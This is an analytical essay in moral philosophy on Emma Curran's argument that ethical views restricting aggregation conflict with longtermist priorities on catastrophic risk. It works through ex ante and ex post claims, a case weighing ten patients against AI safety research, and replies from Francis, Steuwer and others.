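# Emma Curran's argument that non-aggregative ethics conflicts with longtermist priorities on catastrophic risk

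## The question Curran asks and the concepts needed to answer it

Longtermism is the view that in many decisions we should do what most improves the prospects of people in the very far future, a thousand or even a hundred thousand years from now. Its defenders usually argue that so many people may live in the future that even a slim chance of helping them seems to do more good, in total, than anything we could do for people alive today. The philosopher Emma Curran has argued that this reasoning depends on aggregation, which means adding up different people's claims so that many weaker ones can outweigh a stronger one. A person has a claim, which Curran also calls a "complaint", when one available option would leave them better off than another.

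Curran argues that anyone who forbids or limits aggregation has little reason to accept longtermism. Our influence on the distant future is so uncertain that a typical longtermist project improves each future person's prospects only very slightly, so each has only a very weak claim to our help. Without aggregation, these weak claims cannot combine to compete with the claims of people we could reliably help now. Curran concludes that, on such views, we have no duty to fund work on catastrophic risks ahead of helping those people, and are usually not permitted to.

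Curran first made the argument in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (2022), a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. A revised version, *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), appeared in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* and adds replies to two objections. The first is that many real catastrophic risks are larger to begin with than the risk in Curran's central example, a choice between ten patients and AI safety research. The second, which the 2022 paper covered only in a footnote, is that longtermism fares better if one allows for improbability at a later stage of the calculation. The article also limits the conclusion to reasons of beneficence, meaning reasons to do good to others, and leaves open whether we have self-interested reasons to protect the future. Curran's companion chapter, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, in the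 collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), applies the argument to contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is right if it is permitted by principles no one could reasonably reject.

All three texts set aside the non-identity problem. Large-scale choices change who will later be born, so a person living in the year 3000 can hardly object to our choice, since that person would never have existed if we had chosen differently. Curran assumes that future people have ordinary claims. This assumption favours longtermists, and Curran suspects that many philosophers thought it would settle the argument in their favour. The chapter also holds the size of the future population fixed to avoid the separate dispute over whether bringing more people into existence is good.

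### The argument from expected value

The longtermist argument that Curran discusses comes from the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*. Its first step is to estimate the expected number of future people, which is the sum of each possible population multiplied by its probability. Curran reports their figures as at least 100 trillion on a very conservative calculation and at least one quadrillion on a more reasonable one. In the June 2021 version of their paper, 100 trillion is the lowest of three estimates. It assumes that humanity stays on Earth for about a million years, with ten billion lives a century. The other two estimates are far higher, at 10^18 and 10^24, because even a small probability that humanity settles other planets, or that conscious digital beings come to exist, accounts for most of the expected number.

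The second step multiplies these populations by small changes in risk. If 100 trillion people are still to come, then lowering the chance of human extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much, in expectation, as saving a million lives. Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as a benchmark, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They estimate that $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids near Earth would add 300,000 lives on their highest population estimate, 0.3 on the middle one, and 0.00003 on the lowest. Whether finding asteroids does more good per dollar than bednets therefore depends on how large a future one expects.

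Curran grants that long-term projects usually do more expected good than the alternatives. Her argument depends on how that good is distributed, with each member of an enormous group receiving a minute improvement in their prospects.

### From what is best to what we ought to do

Philosophers call claims about value axiological and claims about what we ought to do deontic. Most non-consequentialists hold that the option that would do the most good is not always the one we ought to choose. Side-constraints forbid some ways of producing a good result because they violate someone's rights, and prerogatives allow agents to decline when producing it would ask too much of them. Greaves and MacAskill therefore need a further premise to get from "this would be best" to "we ought to do this". They rely on the principle that one ought to choose an option at least close to the best when a great deal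 of value is at stake, no serious side-constraint stands in the way, and the agent's prerogatives are comparatively minor. Because the future is so large, the stakes in the choices they have in mind are always very high.

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, locates the conflict in this principle. In the cases that make it attractive, such as telling a lie to save ten lives or killing one person to save thousands, each individual on the high-stakes side has at least as much to lose as the individual on the other side. Heikkinen offers a case without that feature, in which we could ensure that nobody in the history of the universe ever breaks a nail, but only by leaving one person to die. With enough nails, the total value at stake can be arbitrarily large, yet many people would still save the one. Heikkinen was answering a 2019 draft,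 in which the principle was looser, but the example works equally well against the 2021 wording. Leaving the person to die breaks no side-constraint of the usual kind, and saving the nails requires no sacrifice from the agent, so the principle would still favour saving the nails.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejected the principle in 2019 on similar grounds, using Scanlon's case of a man who suffers electric shocks in a television transmitter room while a huge audience watches the World Cup. But Mogensen thought the real obstacle to longtermism was the non-identity problem, which Curran leaves out, rather than aggregation. If one certain death took priority over any number of small risks, we would have to treat a single patient rather than vaccinate a whole population, even where vaccination would save billions, and Mogensen thought no one should take that seriously. Curran therefore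 needs a version of the argument that does not rule out ordinary vaccination.

Richard Chappell defends the principle in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, calling it extremely modest. He is replying to Charlotte Unruh, who holds that our duty to help others is inherently limited and leaves us some freedom over whom to help. Suppose, Chappell writes, that someone is drowning and you can send a robot lifeguard by pressing a button under your finger. Refusing to press it because your own cause is music would be indecent. Now suppose that a second button would support the arts, and that only the first button you press will work. Some people may think you could choose the arts over one life, but no one could decently choose them over stopping a genocide. Chappell concludes that any permission to favour our own projects must weaken as the stakes rise.

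This is persuasive against Unruh, but it does not answer Heikkinen's point, because each victim of a genocide stands to lose everything. An opponent of aggregation can agree with Chappell about every button. A commenter on Chappell's post did raise the aggregation objection, crediting it to Mogensen. Chappell answered that if we should prefer the larger total, then we should hope to fail in any duty to act otherwise. That is a real problem for anyone who thinks the outcome with the larger total is preferable but still forbids us to bring it about. One can avoid it by denying that the larger total is always preferable, though the commenter who suggested this reply did not find it very intuitive.

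Chappell's second defence is that even if no duty is involved, a good person wants to choose well, and so wants to know which option is best supported by reasons. This has some force against Unruh, who claims only that we may do less than the best. It does not help against Curran, who holds that the long-term option is often impermissible.

### Why some philosophers restrict aggregation

Curran's own case against unrestricted adding is called Late Train. A driverless train will kill a man lying unconscious on the track unless a bystander pulls a lever to stop it. Stopping the train will make all the passengers somewhat late, but Curran stipulates that the delay has no wider effects, such as a crash in the world economy. Most people think the bystander must pull the lever, no matter how many passengers are aboard. But if lateness is bad at all, unrestricted adding implies that enough late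 passengers would add up to a greater harm than one death.

One could respond that no amount of lateness is worse than a death. Curran dismisses this view as implausible, and Mogensen sets out the standard argument against it. The argument starts with one person in agony. It would be worse for a much larger group to suffer very slightly milder pain, and worse still for an even larger group to suffer pain slightly milder than that. Repeating this step eventually leads to a vast crowd suffering a trivial nuisance. If "worse than" is transitive, that outcome is worse than the original agony.

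The same chain of comparisons does not settle what we ought to do, because "ought to do this rather than that" may not be transitive. Mogensen borrows an example in which you ought to divert a train so that it kills one person instead of five, but ought to let it kill the five rather than push someone into its path who would survive with terrible injuries. If the person you could push is the same person the diverted train would kill, it is false that you ought to divert rather than push, since pushing is better for that person and worse for nobody. Curran therefore focuses on people who can accept that running the man over might produce the better outcome but still deny that we may do it.

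Two deeper reasons support that position. The first is the separateness of persons, an idea that Curran traces to John Rawls and Robert Nozick. Each passenger is only slightly inconvenienced, so adding up their inconvenience to outweigh the man's claim treats it as if one person suffered the total. The second reason, which Curran takes from Frances Kamm, is that we fail to respect the man if we weigh delays against his life, because we don't take seriously what he stands to lose. Philosophers disagree about whether respect requires us to ignore the delays altogether or only to keep them out of our reasons for refusing him help.

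The separateness of persons, taken at full strength, would rule out all adding of harms across people, since nobody experiences the sum of ten people's paralysis. Respect could allow some adding, because paralysis for ten people is not trivial compared with death for one.

Opponents of aggregation hold roughly two kinds of view. On a fully non-aggregative view, we compare claims only in pairs and side with the strongest. Curran notes that such a view can still give grounds for saving five people rather than one when everyone faces the same harm. A partially aggregative view permits adding claims together in some cases. Curran follows a rule Alex Voorhoeve proposed in 2014, on which we should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough, relative to the claim it competes against, to count.

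To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that a claim against death has a strength of 100, a claim against quadriplegia 70 and a claim against lateness 0.01, and that a claim is relevant only if it is at least half as strong as its rival. Ten people facing quadriplegia then outweigh one facing death, by 700 to 100. The claims of a million late passengers would total 10,000, but each is too weak to be relevant, so none counts against the claim of the person facing death. The view therefore matches common opinion in both cases, whereas a fully non-aggregative view would, in the first case, have us save the one person from death and leave ten to become quadriplegic. However, defenders of the view have to decide where to set the threshold and justify that choice.

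### Measuring claims under risk

So far each person's fate has been known in advance, but the effects of longtermist projects are uncertain. When nobody knows who will benefit, there are two ways to measure a claim. An ex ante assessment measures how much an option changes each particular person's expected wellbeing. An ex post assessment lists the harms that someone would suffer, whoever that turns out to be, and discounts each harm by how little the option changes its probability.

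Curran shows the difference with a case called Dose Distribution, adapted from Norman Daniels. We have five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease, and all five doses will almost certainly cure him. Caspar, Donald, Elizabeth, Frances and Gerald are healthy, but exactly one of them will develop the disease, and no one can tell which. One dose each would protect them all.

Ex ante, Bernard has a claim against near-certain death, while each of the five has a claim against a one-in-five risk of death. Compared one to one, Bernard's claim is much stronger than any of theirs. Ex post, the person among the five who would otherwise die also has a claim against death. That claim is no weaker because we cannot name the person, so the two options rank equally.

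Curran then varies the risk to the five. In one variant, there is only a 60 per cent chance that one of them will fall ill. In another, each runs a separate one-in-five risk, so anywhere from none to all five may die. The table gives the strength of the claims in favour of vaccination, where 1 is the strength of a claim against certain death. Bernard's claim is roughly that strong.

| Risk to the five | Ex ante claims | Ex post claims |
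|---|---|---|
| Exactly one will fall ill | five of 0.2 | one of 1 |
| 60% chance that exactly one will | five of 0.12 | one of 0.6 |
| Separate one-in-five risks | five of 0.2 | 0.67, 0.26, 0.06, 0.007 and 0.0003 |

The figures in the bottom row come from the binomial distribution, with 0.67 the chance that at least one person dies, 0.26 the chance that at least two die, and so on. They add up to 1, the same expected number of deaths as in the original case. But the strongest claim has dropped from 1 to 0.67, which is enough for a fully non-aggregative view to favour Bernard. Ex post, then, how a risk is spread across people can change the verdict even when the expected number of deaths stays the same.

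Both methods have problems. The ex post method fits the thought that saving a life matters just as much when we cannot identify the person saved. It also eases Mogensen's worry about vaccination, because if we can be confident that millions would otherwise die, many of those deaths ground claims about as strong as the single patient's. But Heikkinen prefers the ex ante method because of a case simplified from Johann Frick. A million children will die without a vaccine. One vaccine fails in 1 per cent of them, at random. The other works for everyone except 10,000 children with a known gene, whom it will kill. Ten thousand die either way, so the vaccines are equally good on the ex post method, although it seems plainly worse to pick the one that condemns identified children. Curran does not need to decide between the methods, because the argument is made under both, each combined with a fully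 non-aggregative and a partially aggregative view.

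## Curran's assessment of a choice between ten patients and AI safety research

Curran builds the argument around a case called Catastrophic Risk. Arthur, a philanthropist, has enough money for one of two projects. He could pay for a procedure that will almost certainly save ten patients who have run out of other treatments and will certainly die without it. Or he could fund research on AI security. Everyone in a country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI-related catastrophe during their lifetime, and Curran stipulates that Arthur's donation would lower that risk to five in ten million.

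The donation therefore removes a risk of five in ten million for each inhabitant. Across 100 million people, that saves 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than if Arthur treats the patients. Anyone whose only aim is to save as many lives as possible in expectation will fund the research.

The people at risk in this example are already alive, so it is not a case of helping the distant future. Curran uses it because it spreads its benefits as thinly as a typical long-term project does. It also avoids a complication, since nobody can dismiss these people's claims on the ground that they do not exist yet.

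### The inhabitants' claims ex ante

If a claim against certain death again has a strength of 1, each patient's claim is close to 1 and each inhabitant's is 0.0000005. On a fully non-aggregative view, Arthur should compare one patient with one inhabitant. The patient's claim is about two million times stronger, so the patients take priority however many people live in the country. Curran adds that on this view Arthur is obliged to treat the patients, not merely allowed to. Johann Frick and others had already pointed out that ex ante views of this kind give little weight to small risks spread over many people.

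A partially aggregative view might still favour the research, because the inhabitants' claims add up to 50 and the patients' to only 10. That depends on whether a claim against so small a risk is relevant to a claim against near-certain death. Curran argues that it is not, starting from the reasons for restricting aggregation. Nobody will experience the sum of 100 million small changes in prospects, just as nobody in Late Train experiences the sum of the delays. It also seems disrespectful to someone facing death to weigh their claim against a risk that barely affects any one person.

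Curran says that if we looked at outcomes instead of prospects, we would expect many people to die without the research. That is true only if the risks are independent, and Curran later denies that they are in Catastrophic Risk, as part of the ex post argument. The ex ante argument does not depend on this claim about outcomes.

Curran's other argument starts from Voorhoeve's account of what makes a claim relevant, in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015). A weaker claim is relevant if the person who has it could put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim while caring about themselves as much as morality permits and being no more altruistic than it requires. Someone about to become paraplegic may spend their own resources on preventing that instead of saving a stranger's life, but someone about to get a headache may not. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore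 outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. In an online survey that Voorhoeve reports, 64 per cent of 532 respondents, most of them philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, gave answers that fit both of these conclusions. Another 31 per cent would have saved the one life in both cases.

Curran turns this account into the Sacrifice Test. A claim against harm x is relevant to a claim against harm y only if someone who could spare another person y by suffering x would be permitted to refuse. A claim that passes the test may still be irrelevant, but Curran's argument only needs the test to rule claims out.

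Voorhoeve limits the 2015 discussion to choices whose outcomes are certain, so Curran needs a separate case to extend the test to risk. In Risky Rescue, Harry sees a child across the road choking on a sweet. The child will probably suffocate unless Harry helps, and nobody else can. Harry sees no traffic, but visibility is poor, and there is a very small chance that a vehicle will kill him as he crosses. Curran expects most people to agree that Harry would be wrong not to cross. If so, a claim against a tiny risk of death fails the test when it competes with a claim against a large risk of death, and the inhabitants' claims are as irrelevant to the patients' claims as headaches are.

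Some people react differently when the example is more abstract, for instance if saving the choking person means entering a lottery with a small chance of death. Curran is not sure she shares that reaction, and would give more weight to how people handle risk in everyday situations, especially if a moral theory is meant to be used in practice. That preference is reasonable but not decisive, because people are so used to roads that they may barely notice the danger, and so the everyday example could be the misleading one. But when the risk is only five in ten million, it is hard to believe that Harry could refuse under either description.

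Brown (2022), in *Aggregation and self-sacrifice*, raises a more serious objection to the test itself, which is that Voorhoeve's proposal creates a spurious link between favouring aggregation and favouring egoism. The more selfishness one permits, the more claims pass the test and the more aggregation one has to accept. In Arthur's choice, this has the odd result that someone who thinks Harry may stay on the pavement has to take the inhabitants' small claims more seriously than someone who thinks Harry must cross, and so moves closer to the longtermist. Curran's appeal to separateness and respect avoids this objection, but it is less precise about when a claim is too small to be relevant. Tomi Francis rejects the verdict itself, arguing that we should sometimes prevent a small risk to a great many people even when we could instead prevent certain harm to a few.

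### Independent risks ex post

A longtermist who wants to restrict aggregation could turn to the ex post method, which does not require anyone in particular to gain much. Curran first considers a variant of the case in which the risks are independent, as they would be if faulty AI systems killed people one at a time in unrelated accidents. The research would reduce the number of deaths from about 100 (almost certainly between 70 and 130) to about 50 (almost certainly between 30 and 75). Arthur cannot name anyone he would save, but he can be confident of saving dozens.

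To work out individual claims, we need a way to refer to people whose identity depends on what happens. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, ranks everyone within each possible outcome from worst off to best off, and assigns claims to "the worst off", "the second worst off" and so on. In the independent variant, the worst-off inhabitant will almost certainly die whatever Arthur does, and so has virtually no claim on him. The 75th worst off will almost certainly die without the research and survive if it is done, which gives them a claim of strength greater than 0.99. Fifty of the claims, from the 51st to the 100th, are stronger than 0.5. Curran simplifies this to fifty claims against death.

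Fifty claims of this kind outweigh the patients' ten on a partially aggregative view. On a fully non-aggregative view, the strongest claims on each side are about equal, so the research takes priority if the view allows ties to be broken by the number of claims. Curran accepts that this reasoning would oblige Arthur to fund the research. In Dose Distribution, by contrast, the five healthy people had no claim stronger than 0.67 because their risks were independent. With 100 million people, the number of deaths is much more predictable, which makes the claims stronger.

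### Correlated risks ex post

An AI catastrophe of the kind Curran has in mind would kill everyone at once, so either all the inhabitants die or none do. Curran thinks the same is at least roughly true of many other risks that longtermists worry about, including pandemics. In the original case, then, Arthur faces a one-in-a-million chance of 100 million deaths if he treats the patients, and a five-in-ten-million chance of the same disaster if he funds the research. There is no possible outcome in which exactly 50 or 100 inhabitants die.

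Ranking people no longer produces any strong claims, because the worst-off and best-off inhabitants share the same fate. Each has a claim against death, which Curran discounts by 99.99995 per cent because the donation lowers the chance of that death by only five in ten million. This leaves a claim with a strength of 0.0000005, the same as its strength ex ante.

Steuwer had already drawn this contrast. In the case called Guns, an automated gun points at each of 40 million Californians, and each gun has an independent one-in-40-million chance of firing. In Gas, a cloud drifting over California has a one-in-40-million chance of turning toxic and killing everyone. Both cases involve one expected death, but in Guns there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one person dies, so the worst-off person has a strong claim. In Gas, each person has a claim only against a one-in-40-million risk, which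 Steuwer likens to the risks people take when they cross the road or swim in the ocean.

An ex post assessment uses probabilities, even though the catastrophe will either happen or not. A commenter questioned this under a *Summary* of Curran's 2022 paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggesting that only people who actually suffer harm should have ex post claims. The reply was that we have to choose before we know the outcome, so a method that waits for it gives no guidance. We also cannot count every possible death at full strength, because if curing someone's migraine created a one-in-100-billion chance of killing a bystander, the bystander's undiscounted claim would forbid the cure.

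Discounting is therefore necessary, but the result depends on when we do it. Someone who accepts unrestricted aggregation can add up 100 million claims against death and then discount the total, which leaves the equivalent of "roughly fifty" deaths. Curran argues that opponents of aggregation have to discount each claim separately. On a fully non-aggregative view, we then compare a claim of 0.0000005 with a patient's claim of almost 1 and favour the patients, just as we did ex ante.

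For partially aggregative views, Curran again argues that the inhabitants' claims are irrelevant, unless one judges relevance before discounting, which Curran rejects. Curran considers what Arthur could say to the ten patients if he let them die. If the risks were independent, he could tell them that about fifty other people would otherwise have died. He cannot say this if the risks are correlated, because he is almost certain that nobody would have died if he had treated the patients. Curran concludes that Arthur does not "reasonably expect" to save any lives by funding the research, and that setting such heavily discounted claims against the patients' is disrespectful in the same way as counting the delays in Late Train. The claims also fail the Sacrifice Test, since nobody may leave another person to die to avoid a five-in-ten-million risk of their own death.

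### From fifty expected lives to no one saved

Curran is right about the probability. An expected value need not be a likely or even possible outcome. For example, the average roll of a fair die is 3.5, which no single roll can produce. Arthur's donation has a one in two million chance of preventing a catastrophe, so he should be nearly certain that it will save nobody.

Whether this matters morally is harder to settle. Curran holds that mathematical expectations have no moral weight of their own, but are useful because we can often use them to predict what will happen, and so what we can say to the people we fail to help. When the expected number of deaths is a poor predictor, as with correlated risks, two options with the same expected number can call for different treatment. In the 2022 paper, Curran therefore rejects what Steuwer calls Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss, the principle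 that we should treat cases alike if they differ only in how the possible losses are distributed across outcomes.

But one can support that principle without giving expectations any weight of their own. Steuwer argues that dying is just as bad for a person whether they die alone or with millions of others. If so, the possibility that many people will die should balance the greater likelihood that nobody will. An ex post view that abandons the principle has to count the first death in a disaster for more than each further death. It also neglects people who cannot be identified in advance, which is the objection its supporters usually raise against the ex ante view. Steuwer thinks this is a problem for ex post views and prefers a version of the ex ante view. Curran's reply explains why the two cases feel different, but it does not answer this argument.

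Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, also rejects the principle, but for a reason that does little to support Curran. Suppose you must either fire a revolver at someone, with one round in its six chambers, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Zameska argues that contractualists should destroy the box, because they owe justification only to actual people and there may be nobody inside. The inhabitants in Arthur's case all certainly exist, so this is no reason to rank their claims below the patients'. Zameska's argument also seems to imply that contractualists should destroy the box when it has a one-in-six chance of containing a hundred people. Zameska grants that this looks extremely implausible, but attributes it to contractualism's general resistance to aggregation.

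A 2016 paper by Marc Lipsitch, Nicholas G. Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt defends the opposite view, arguing that there is "no ethical reason" to treat unpredictable deaths differently from predictable ones. It adds that deaths which are unpredictable for one decision-maker may become predictable across a whole society. If a government takes a hundred separate decisions, each with a one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand people, it can be almost certain of saving many lives, even though no single decision is likely to save anyone. Applying Curran's reasoning to one decision at a time would miss this. The point has less force in Arthur's case, because success would become likely only after millions of separate decisions at his odds, and many of the catastrophes that longtermists fear could happen only once.

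Curran's test also leaves open how likely success has to be before Arthur can reasonably expect it. Suppose the 100 million inhabitants live in a million towns of 100 people each, and each town faces a separate one-in-a-million risk of being wiped out, which the research would halve. The research still saves 50 lives in expectation. It lowers the chance that at least one town is lost from 63 to 39 per cent, so the hundred worst-off people each have a claim of about 0.24. If a claim has to be half as strong as its rival to be relevant, these claims do not count and Arthur should treat the patients. If a fifth is enough, they add up to about 24 and outweigh the patients' ten. For risks between fully independent and fully correlated, the verdict therefore depends on a threshold that Curran does not set.

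Ordinary moral judgment does not clearly support a special preference for predictable rescues either. In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo asked people about a ship's captain who can save some of the 50 people on an island for certain, or attempt a rescue that will save either all of them or none. The expected number of survivors was the same either way. The least popular of the three possible answers was that the captain must choose the certain rescue. Many respondents thought either choice permissible, and many thought the captain had to take the gamble. About half the participants failed an attention check, which left 201 usable responses. More importantly, the gamble had either a 90 or a 10 per cent chance of success, and even the lower figure is 200,000 times Arthur's. A lottery also decided who would survive the certain rescue, so nobody on the island was in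 the position of Arthur's ten patients, who know that they will die if he chooses the research.

### What the ex post method costs

Curran thinks longtermists would have been uncomfortable relying on the ex post method even if it had favoured the research. It violates the ex ante Pareto principle, on which we should prefer an option that improves everyone's prospects. Suppose a policy gives each of a million people a modest benefit at a one-in-a-million risk of death, and exactly one of them will die. Everyone might sensibly want the policy. But the person who will die has an ex post claim far stronger than anyone's claim to the benefit, so a view that restricts aggregation forbids the policy. Curran also cites objections that ex post views are too sensitive to risk, forbid too much, and have trouble with decomposition, the problem of how our judgment of a large policy should relate to our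 judgment of the smaller acts that make it up.

Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, finds both methods unsatisfactory and proposes combining them, so that people can object both to the harms they suffer and to the risks they have to live under. For a longtermist who restricts aggregation, though, accepting the drawbacks of the ex post method helps only when the risks are independent enough for the deaths to be predictable.

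| View | Independent risks | Correlated risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, fully non-aggregative | Patients | Patients |
| Ex ante, partially aggregative | Patients | Patients |
| Ex post, fully non-aggregative | Research, if numbers decide between equal claims | Patients |
| Ex post, partially aggregative | Research | Patients |

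## Whether a small risk of death can count against a certain death

On a partially aggregative view, the ten patients take priority over the 100 million inhabitants only because Curran judges each inhabitant's claim too weak to be relevant. The dispute is therefore about whether we may add up the claims of people who each face a tiny risk of death and weigh the total against a certain death.

### Judging relevance before discounting

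In the 2025 article, Curran considers a proposal from Kacper Kowalczyk that would reverse the verdict. Curran first discounts each possible death for its improbability, which leaves a claim worth 0.0000005 of a death, and then asks whether a claim that small is relevant. Kowalczyk instead compares the harms at full size first. One death is relevant to another, so all 100 million claims count. We then add them up and discount the total, which gives 50 deaths against the patients' ten.

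Curran replies with the case of a new flight path over a remote island. The route would save many passengers a lot of time but expose the island's only inhabitant to a tiny risk of being killed by a falling plane. Most people would allow it. But if we compare the harms before discounting them for probability, the passengers' convenience is too minor to count against the islander's death, however unlikely a crash is. We could then never impose any risk of serious harm for a lesser benefit. Lazar makes the same point in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* about driving to the shops, which carries a very low probability of killing someone.

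This is a good objection to Kowalczyk's rule, but the rule uses the undiscounted harm both to let the inhabitants' claims count against the patients' certain deaths and to let the islander's claim exclude the passengers' claims. The flight path case shows only that the second use is a mistake.

### Francis's argument that small risks are relevant

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, keeps the first use and drops the second. In the central case, Deaths vs Risks of Death, a hundred Texans face certain death, and eight million New Yorkers face a one-in-10,000 chance that all of them will be killed. We know everyone's name, and we can either save the Texans or remove the risk to the New Yorkers, which would save 800 lives in expectation. The standard ex ante and ex post views both imply that we should save the Texans. Francis assumes that some form of partial aggregation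 is correct and argues from two premises that we should instead remove the risk to the New Yorkers.

The first premise is that many randomly chosen victims can outweigh one identified victim. Suppose a lottery will select exactly 800 of the eight million New Yorkers to die, and we can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Ex ante, Ted has a claim of 1 and each New Yorker has a claim of 0.0001. If claims that small are irrelevant, we have to save Ted. Francis thinks this is clearly wrong, and gives a more extreme case in which a trillion of the quintillion people in Andromeda will die at random unless we let Ted lose his left hand. Each person there runs only a one-in-a-million risk, so the standard ex ante view seems to favour saving Ted's hand.

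Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante method, recognises the problem and adds separate reasons to improve people's wellbeing, which can favour the larger group. Francis replies that these reasons would need their own limit on aggregation, or enough headaches would still outweigh a death. A limit that worked under risk would already give an adequate partially aggregative view, so the ex ante claims would be unnecessary.

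Francis calls the second premise the Individualist Restriction on Claims. It holds that the strength and relevance of a person's claim cannot depend on how many equally strong claims compete with it, as long as there is at least one. They also cannot depend on whether we could satisfy other people's claims at the same time. The restriction still allows us to add up claims once we have judged them relevant. Francis defends it by appealing to the separateness of persons. If someone says that a million headaches should count against a death because together they are so bad, the obvious answer is that each headache must be serious enough to count by itself.

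The conclusion follows in three steps. By the first premise, we should save the 800 rather than Ted. A partially aggregative view can explain this only if a claim against a one-in-10,000 risk of death is relevant to a claim against certain death. By the second premise, if only one New Yorker is in the lottery, at the same risk, that person's claim is still relevant. Finally, the other New Yorkers rejoin the lottery, but now either all the New Yorkers die or none do. Nobody's own risk has changed, so every claim is still relevant. The New Yorkers' claims add up to 800 and the Texans' to 100.

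The second step matters most for Curran. A risk to only one person is neither independent of other people's risks nor correlated with them, so any moral difference between independent and correlated risks must come from what happens to other people. By the second premise, that cannot affect anyone's claim. But Curran's ex post assessment depends on such a difference, because it yields strong claims only when the risks are independent, even though each particular inhabitant's prospects are the same either way.

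Curran can resist the argument, but in a different way under each method. Under the ex ante method, she has to reject the first premise and say that we should save Ted. Under the ex post method, she can accept the first premise, because exactly 800 people will die, but she has to reject the second. Since she wants her conclusion to hold under both methods, both replies need a defence.

### The case against ex post views

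Francis also argues directly against the ex post method with a case called Fair Lottery. In this case, 99 million people each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and anyone whose number comes up will die. We can either stop the lottery or spare 99 million other people a broken finger each. There is a 99 per cent chance that someone will die, so an ex post view treats the case as if a single person held 99 million tickets. A broken finger is irrelevant to near-certain death, so the view would require us to stop the lottery.

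Now suppose Bill is the only entrant and holds one ticket. Francis thinks it is clear that we may prevent the broken fingers. After all, we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital, even though roughly one in every ten million car trips in the United States causes a fatal injury. But Bill runs the same one-in-100-million risk in both cases. On an ex post view, then, whether the fingers count depends on how many other people hold tickets, which violates the Individualist Restriction.

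A defender of the ex post method could say that the strong claim belongs to whoever will die. Michael Otsuka has argued that this person is real, even if nobody can yet say who it is. Francis asks us to suppose that it is Bill. If Bill also has a strong claim when he is the only entrant, we cannot know whether we may prevent the broken fingers until we know the result of the draw. If he does not have a strong claim in that case, the strength of his claim depends on other people.

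Steuwer's label "the worst off", which Curran adopts, raises the same difficulty. Francis proposes that when everyone has the same information, each person's claim should match their own estimate of their risk. No entrant in Fair Lottery believes they face a 99 per cent risk, so nobody has a claim of that strength. Francis has no general solution for cases where the people at risk know more than the person deciding. For example, if a virus will kill Superman, and we know only that Superman is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne, it is unclear whether to count one certain death or two 50 per cent chances of death.

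### Three kinds of claim strength

Francis now has to explain how a claim against a tiny risk of death can count against a certain death even though it cannot exclude a claim against a broken finger. Francis answers that "strength" covers three properties. Aggregative strength is how much a relevant claim adds to the total. Relevance-retaining strength is how well a claim stays relevant when it competes with stronger ones. Irrelevance-making strength is how well a claim excludes weaker ones.

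Other partially aggregative views assume that these three kinds of strength always match. Francis measures aggregative and irrelevance-making strength by a person's expected loss, but measures relevance-retaining strength by the worst harm the person might suffer. The table shows the result, with an invented value of 0.001 for a broken finger.

| Claim against | Aggregative | Relevance-retaining | Irrelevance-making |
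|---|---|---|---|
| Certain death | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A one-in-10,000 risk of death | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| A certain broken finger | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The small risk of death can compete with the certain death because its relevance-retaining strength is 1. A broken finger can compete with the small risk but not with the certain death. So in Fair Lottery, we should spare the 99 million people their broken fingers.

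Francis cites Curran's 2022 paper but does not apply the new view to Arthur's choice or to the flight path, so the following is inferred from that view's rules. Each of the 100 million inhabitants might lose their life, so their claims are relevant to the patients' claims. Each inhabitant's claim has an aggregative strength of 0.0000005. Together these claims have a strength of 50, compared with ten for the patients' claims, so Arthur should fund the research. The patients' claims would outweigh the inhabitants' only if the country had fewer than 20 million inhabitants.

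The view also permits the flight path. If the islander faces a one-in-ten-million risk of death, the irrelevance-making strength of that claim is 0.0000001, far too little to exclude even a modest delay. In Late Train, by contrast, the man on the track faces certain death, so his claim excludes the delays and the bystander must stop the train. Francis can therefore agree with Curran about both cases and still reject Curran's verdict on Arthur.

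However, the definition of relevance-retaining strength needs some revision. Suppose stopping the train would also give each passenger a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal fall. The worst possible outcome for each passenger is then death, so their claims become relevant, even though almost all of their expected loss is still lateness. With enough passengers, the lateness would outweigh the man's life. The obvious remedy is to judge each possible harm separately, so that the risk of death counts and the lateness does not. This would not affect Arthur's choice, because the inhabitants have only a risk of death at stake.

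Steuwer's 2021 objection to the general idea of treating small risks as relevant is harder to avoid. Imagine that we can save only one of two people, and that saving one of them requires calling an ambulance, which puts others at a tiny risk of death. If that risk is relevant, it breaks the tie, and we are required to save the person who does not need the ambulance. Frances Kamm had argued that we should not save one person over another just because doing so also cures a sore throat, and a tiny risk seems an equally poor reason to give the person we leave to die.

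But Francis does not think that saving the New Yorkers would disrespect the Texans, even if it turned out to be wrong. Anyone who shares both reactions may suspect that the size of the group affects whether a small risk counts, which the second premise denies.

### Trivial harms and statistical deaths

The main drawback of Francis's view is that many trivial harms can outweigh a death when nobody knows who will die. Suppose that one Californian, chosen at random, will be killed unless we let everyone in Texas suffer a migraine. Each Californian faces only a tiny risk, so no Californian's claim can exclude the Texans' claims to avoid a migraine. On this view, we should prevent the migraines if there are enough Texans. The standard ex ante view has the same implication.

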